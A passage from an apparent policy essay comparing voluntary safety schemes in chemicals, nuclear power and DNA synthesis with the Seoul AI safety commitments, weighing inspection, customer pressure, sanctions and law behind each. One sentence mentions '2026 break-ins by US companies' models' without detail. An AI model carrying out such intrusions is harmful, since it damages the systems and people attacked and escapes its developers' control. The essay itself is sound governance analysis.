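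If AI companies behave similarly, they will mostly keep the Seoul promises that also help them, such as protecting unreleased weights from theft. They will be much less likely to abandon a finished model when the pledge requires it, since that is expensive and mainly protects other people.

### Inspectors and customers

Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory from 2005, so researchers could test whether inspection would make the program more effective. It doesn't seem to have done so. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the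 same years.

One possible reason is that the original codes prescribed procedures rather than results. An auditor can confirm that a company has a waste-reduction plan even if its waste hasn't fallen. The programme's successor body, the American Chemistry Council, reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo third-party audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 per cent since 2017. Without a comparison with non-members, these figures don't show how much the programme contributed.

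Customers may influence compliance more than auditors do. Christmann and Taylor (2006), in *Firm self-regulation through international certifiable standards*, studied companies in China certified to ISO's international management standards. These companies adjusted how fully they complied according to what their customers wanted, how closely customers checked, and whether they expected customers to punish them for falling short. A certificate therefore might not show whether a company followed the standard every day or only tidied its paperwork before inspections.

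The US chemical companies that joined Responsible Care and carried on much as before were doing something similar, so the habit is not peculiarly Chinese. The pattern does suggest that large customers could influence developers in both countries by asking for a safety framework before they sign a contract. Zhipu sells subscriptions and could lose such a contract, but someone who downloads its weights for free has nothing to withhold. And a bank that buys access to a model from OpenAI or Zhipu cares mostly about whether it works, and has less reason to pay for tests of whether the model could help a stranger make a weapon.

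### Reactor operators after Chernobyl

Nuclear power is the best example of safety cooperation across a political divide. The 1986 Chernobyl accident damaged confidence in reactors everywhere, including those of a different design. In May 1989, operators from 31 countries met in Moscow to sign the charter of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Experts Unite to Prevent Future Accidents* (1989). WANO (2026) still gives Chernobyl as the reason it exists.

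The operators started by visiting each other's plants. Within two years, staff from every nuclear plant in the Soviet Union had been to plants in the West, and Western staff had been to every Soviet plant, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power*. They then began peer reviews, in which a team from other companies spends time at a plant and tells its operator what to improve. WANO carried out the first at Paks in Hungary in 1992. By the end of 2009, every commercial nuclear plant in the world had received at least one.

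The members of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) include all the world's nuclear operators, so Chinese and US companies already take part in the same system of safety reviews. WANO was founded before the Soviet Union dissolved and still operates. In 2012 it opened an office in Hong Kong for teams that inspect new reactors before they start up, because most new reactors were being built in that region.

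An operator that ignores a review by the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) gets follow-up visits and special reports, and WANO may eventually confront its board. The reviews stay private. According to World Nuclear News' *WANO looks to build on achievements as nuclear capacity grows*, WANO relies on discretion and trust because operators speak more openly when they don't expect their comments to be published. The Seoul Commitments take almost the opposite approach, relying on publication.

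WANO copied much of its method from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US operators set up after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. INPO is stricter. It rates every plant, and the rating affects what the operator pays for insurance. It can also turn to a government regulator. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice given the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. WANO works across many legal systems and has no such regulator to turn to, although each plant also answers to its own country's authorities.

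It is harder to establish whether peer review made reactors safer. INPO's chief executive told a US inquiry in 2010 that the typical American plant had gone from seven automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s to none. But every US operator belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members for comparison, and government rules and experience probably helped too.

The Fukushima accident in 2011 exposed a weakness in WANO's reviews. The plant had been reviewed like every other, but reviewers had concentrated on how operators ran their reactors and had mostly ignored design. WANO said the accident "was not a failure of WANO" but admitted to gaps. Its members, who had founded WANO 22 years earlier in response to Chernobyl, then agreed to reviews every four years, some attention to design, and sanctions for operators that don't comply.

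### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order face a problem closer to that of AI developers, because a customer could use their product to make a dangerous virus. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) follow a common procedure in which they check who the customer is, compare each order with a database of regulated pathogens, keep records, and refuse or report suspicious orders.

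Five companies, including the US firm Integrated DNA Technologies, founded the IGSC in November 2009. BGI Bio-Solutions, the gene synthesis company of China's BGI, had joined by April 2017, according to the IGSC's *International Gene Synthesis Consortium Adds New Global Members To Advance Biosecurity Objectives* (2017). Membership reached 23 in 2022. Unlike the nuclear operators, these companies compete for the same customers.

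*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes DNA synthesis companies that acted before any disaster because they wanted sensible rules in place and feared that legislators would write bad ones. A Guardian reporter had also embarrassed the industry in 2006 by ordering a short, harmless piece of smallpox DNA to a house in London. An earlier consortium, formed in 2006, relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive, which is a warning for a pledge like Seoul's that has no staff.

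Competition nearly lowered the standard from the start. In July 2009, two of the largest manufacturers proposed an automatic check with no human analysis, which would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough. Critics said it was worse than what many companies already did. The manufacturers dropped the idea by September and helped found the IGSC in November. Public criticism worked, probably because outsiders could see exactly what the companies proposed to leave out.

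Outsiders find it much harder to see whether members keep their commitments. Before joining, a company must show that it can screen orders, but no retesting is required afterwards, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). An opinion article in DC Journal reports that when an MIT laboratory tested suppliers in an exercise overseen by the FBI, 12 of 13 IGSC members sent material that their checks should have stopped. The members may have screened the orders as promised and missed the danger, in which case the standard itself was too weak.

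Beal and Alexanian (2025), in *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, write that there is still no agreed way to verify that a company screens effectively. Companies that screen properly bear the cost and may lose customers who want their orders quickly and with few questions, so customer pressure works against safety. The policy institute IFP concludes that two decades of voluntary measures have not achieved enough coverage or effectiveness.

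The main law behind the promise is export control. More than 50 countries have export rules that make some screening necessary, but a supplier usually faces a penalty only if it ships dangerous material abroad without a licence. The United States went further in 2024 by tying research funding to screening, then ordered a rewrite of that policy in May 2025. In June 2026, Epstein and colleagues called the way forward uncertain.

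### What the Seoul commitments have

The table compares the supports behind each scheme.

| Support | Responsible Care | WANO | IGSC | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared disaster | Bhopal | Chernobyl, then Fukushima | None | None |
| Outside inspection | Compulsory from 2005 | Regular visits by other operators | A test on joining | Optional |
| Pressure from customers | Unclear | Unclear; insurers matter in the US | Often against screening | Not part of the pledge |
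| Expulsion or other sanctions | Possible, but no expulsions by 2000 | Sanctions agreed in 2011 | Unclear | None |
| Law behind the promise | US safety and pollution law | National nuclear regulators | Mainly export controls | State law for large US developers; little on severe risks in China |

The Seoul commitments have only the last of these to any significant degree, and only on one side. King and Lenox suggest that a voluntary scheme needs "informed outsiders", people who can find out what a company is doing and penalise it for doing badly. In AI, different organisations hold those two powers. METR and the British AI Security Institute know a lot about models but can't punish anyone, while China's CAC can block a launch but does not require tests for severe risks. California's attorney general comes closest to having both powers.

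A shared disaster might supply some of what is missing, but it might also fail to bring the two sides together. After Chernobyl, the public worried about reactors in general, but if a Chinese model caused a catastrophe, many Americans might blame China, and US developers could gain business. The reverse could happen in China after an American accident. After the 2026 break-ins by US companies' models, only US companies signed the White House accord.

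### Where the comparison breaks down

Reactor operators could share safety lessons more easily than AI developers can. A power station in Ukraine did not compete for customers with one in Georgia or Pennsylvania, so its managers lost nothing by telling American visitors how to avoid an accident. The visits also took place late in the Cold War, when relations between the governments were improving. Zhipu and OpenAI both want to sell the most capable model, so a head start matters far more to them. Similar visits would also be difficult because export laws restrict the technical details the companies could discuss.

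DNA suppliers are more like AI companies in how they compete than nuclear operators are, and their scheme has weaker checks than the nuclear one. Less competition, powerful regulators and plants that inspectors can walk around may all help explain why the nuclear scheme has stronger checks, but there are too few cases to tell how much each matters.

AI also changes much faster. *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* noted in 2019 that the IGSC had updated its procedure only once in a decade, and WANO now reviews a plant every four years. Zhipu's score on a test of exploiting software flaws more than doubled between two models released about two months apart. A fixed common standard for AI could be out of date before every company had adopted it. That is a fair argument for letting companies revise their own thresholds, as the Seoul text does. WANO's inspections before start-up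 would suit AI better than its four-year cycle because they come just before the dangerous step, and they would matter most for models with open weights.

DNA suppliers have also made progress without agreeing on everything. An IGSC working group sorted genetic sequences by whether its members thought a supplier should flag them. The members agreed on 76.4 per cent, disagreed on 5.1 per cent, and set aside the rest because scientists knew too little about them. Beal and Alexanian propose enforcing a standard only where there is agreement and openly marking the disputed cases. They expect companies that already comply to support enforcement, because it would raise costs for competitors that don't. Chinese and US developers could try the same approach with test results, starting with those both would call intolerable.
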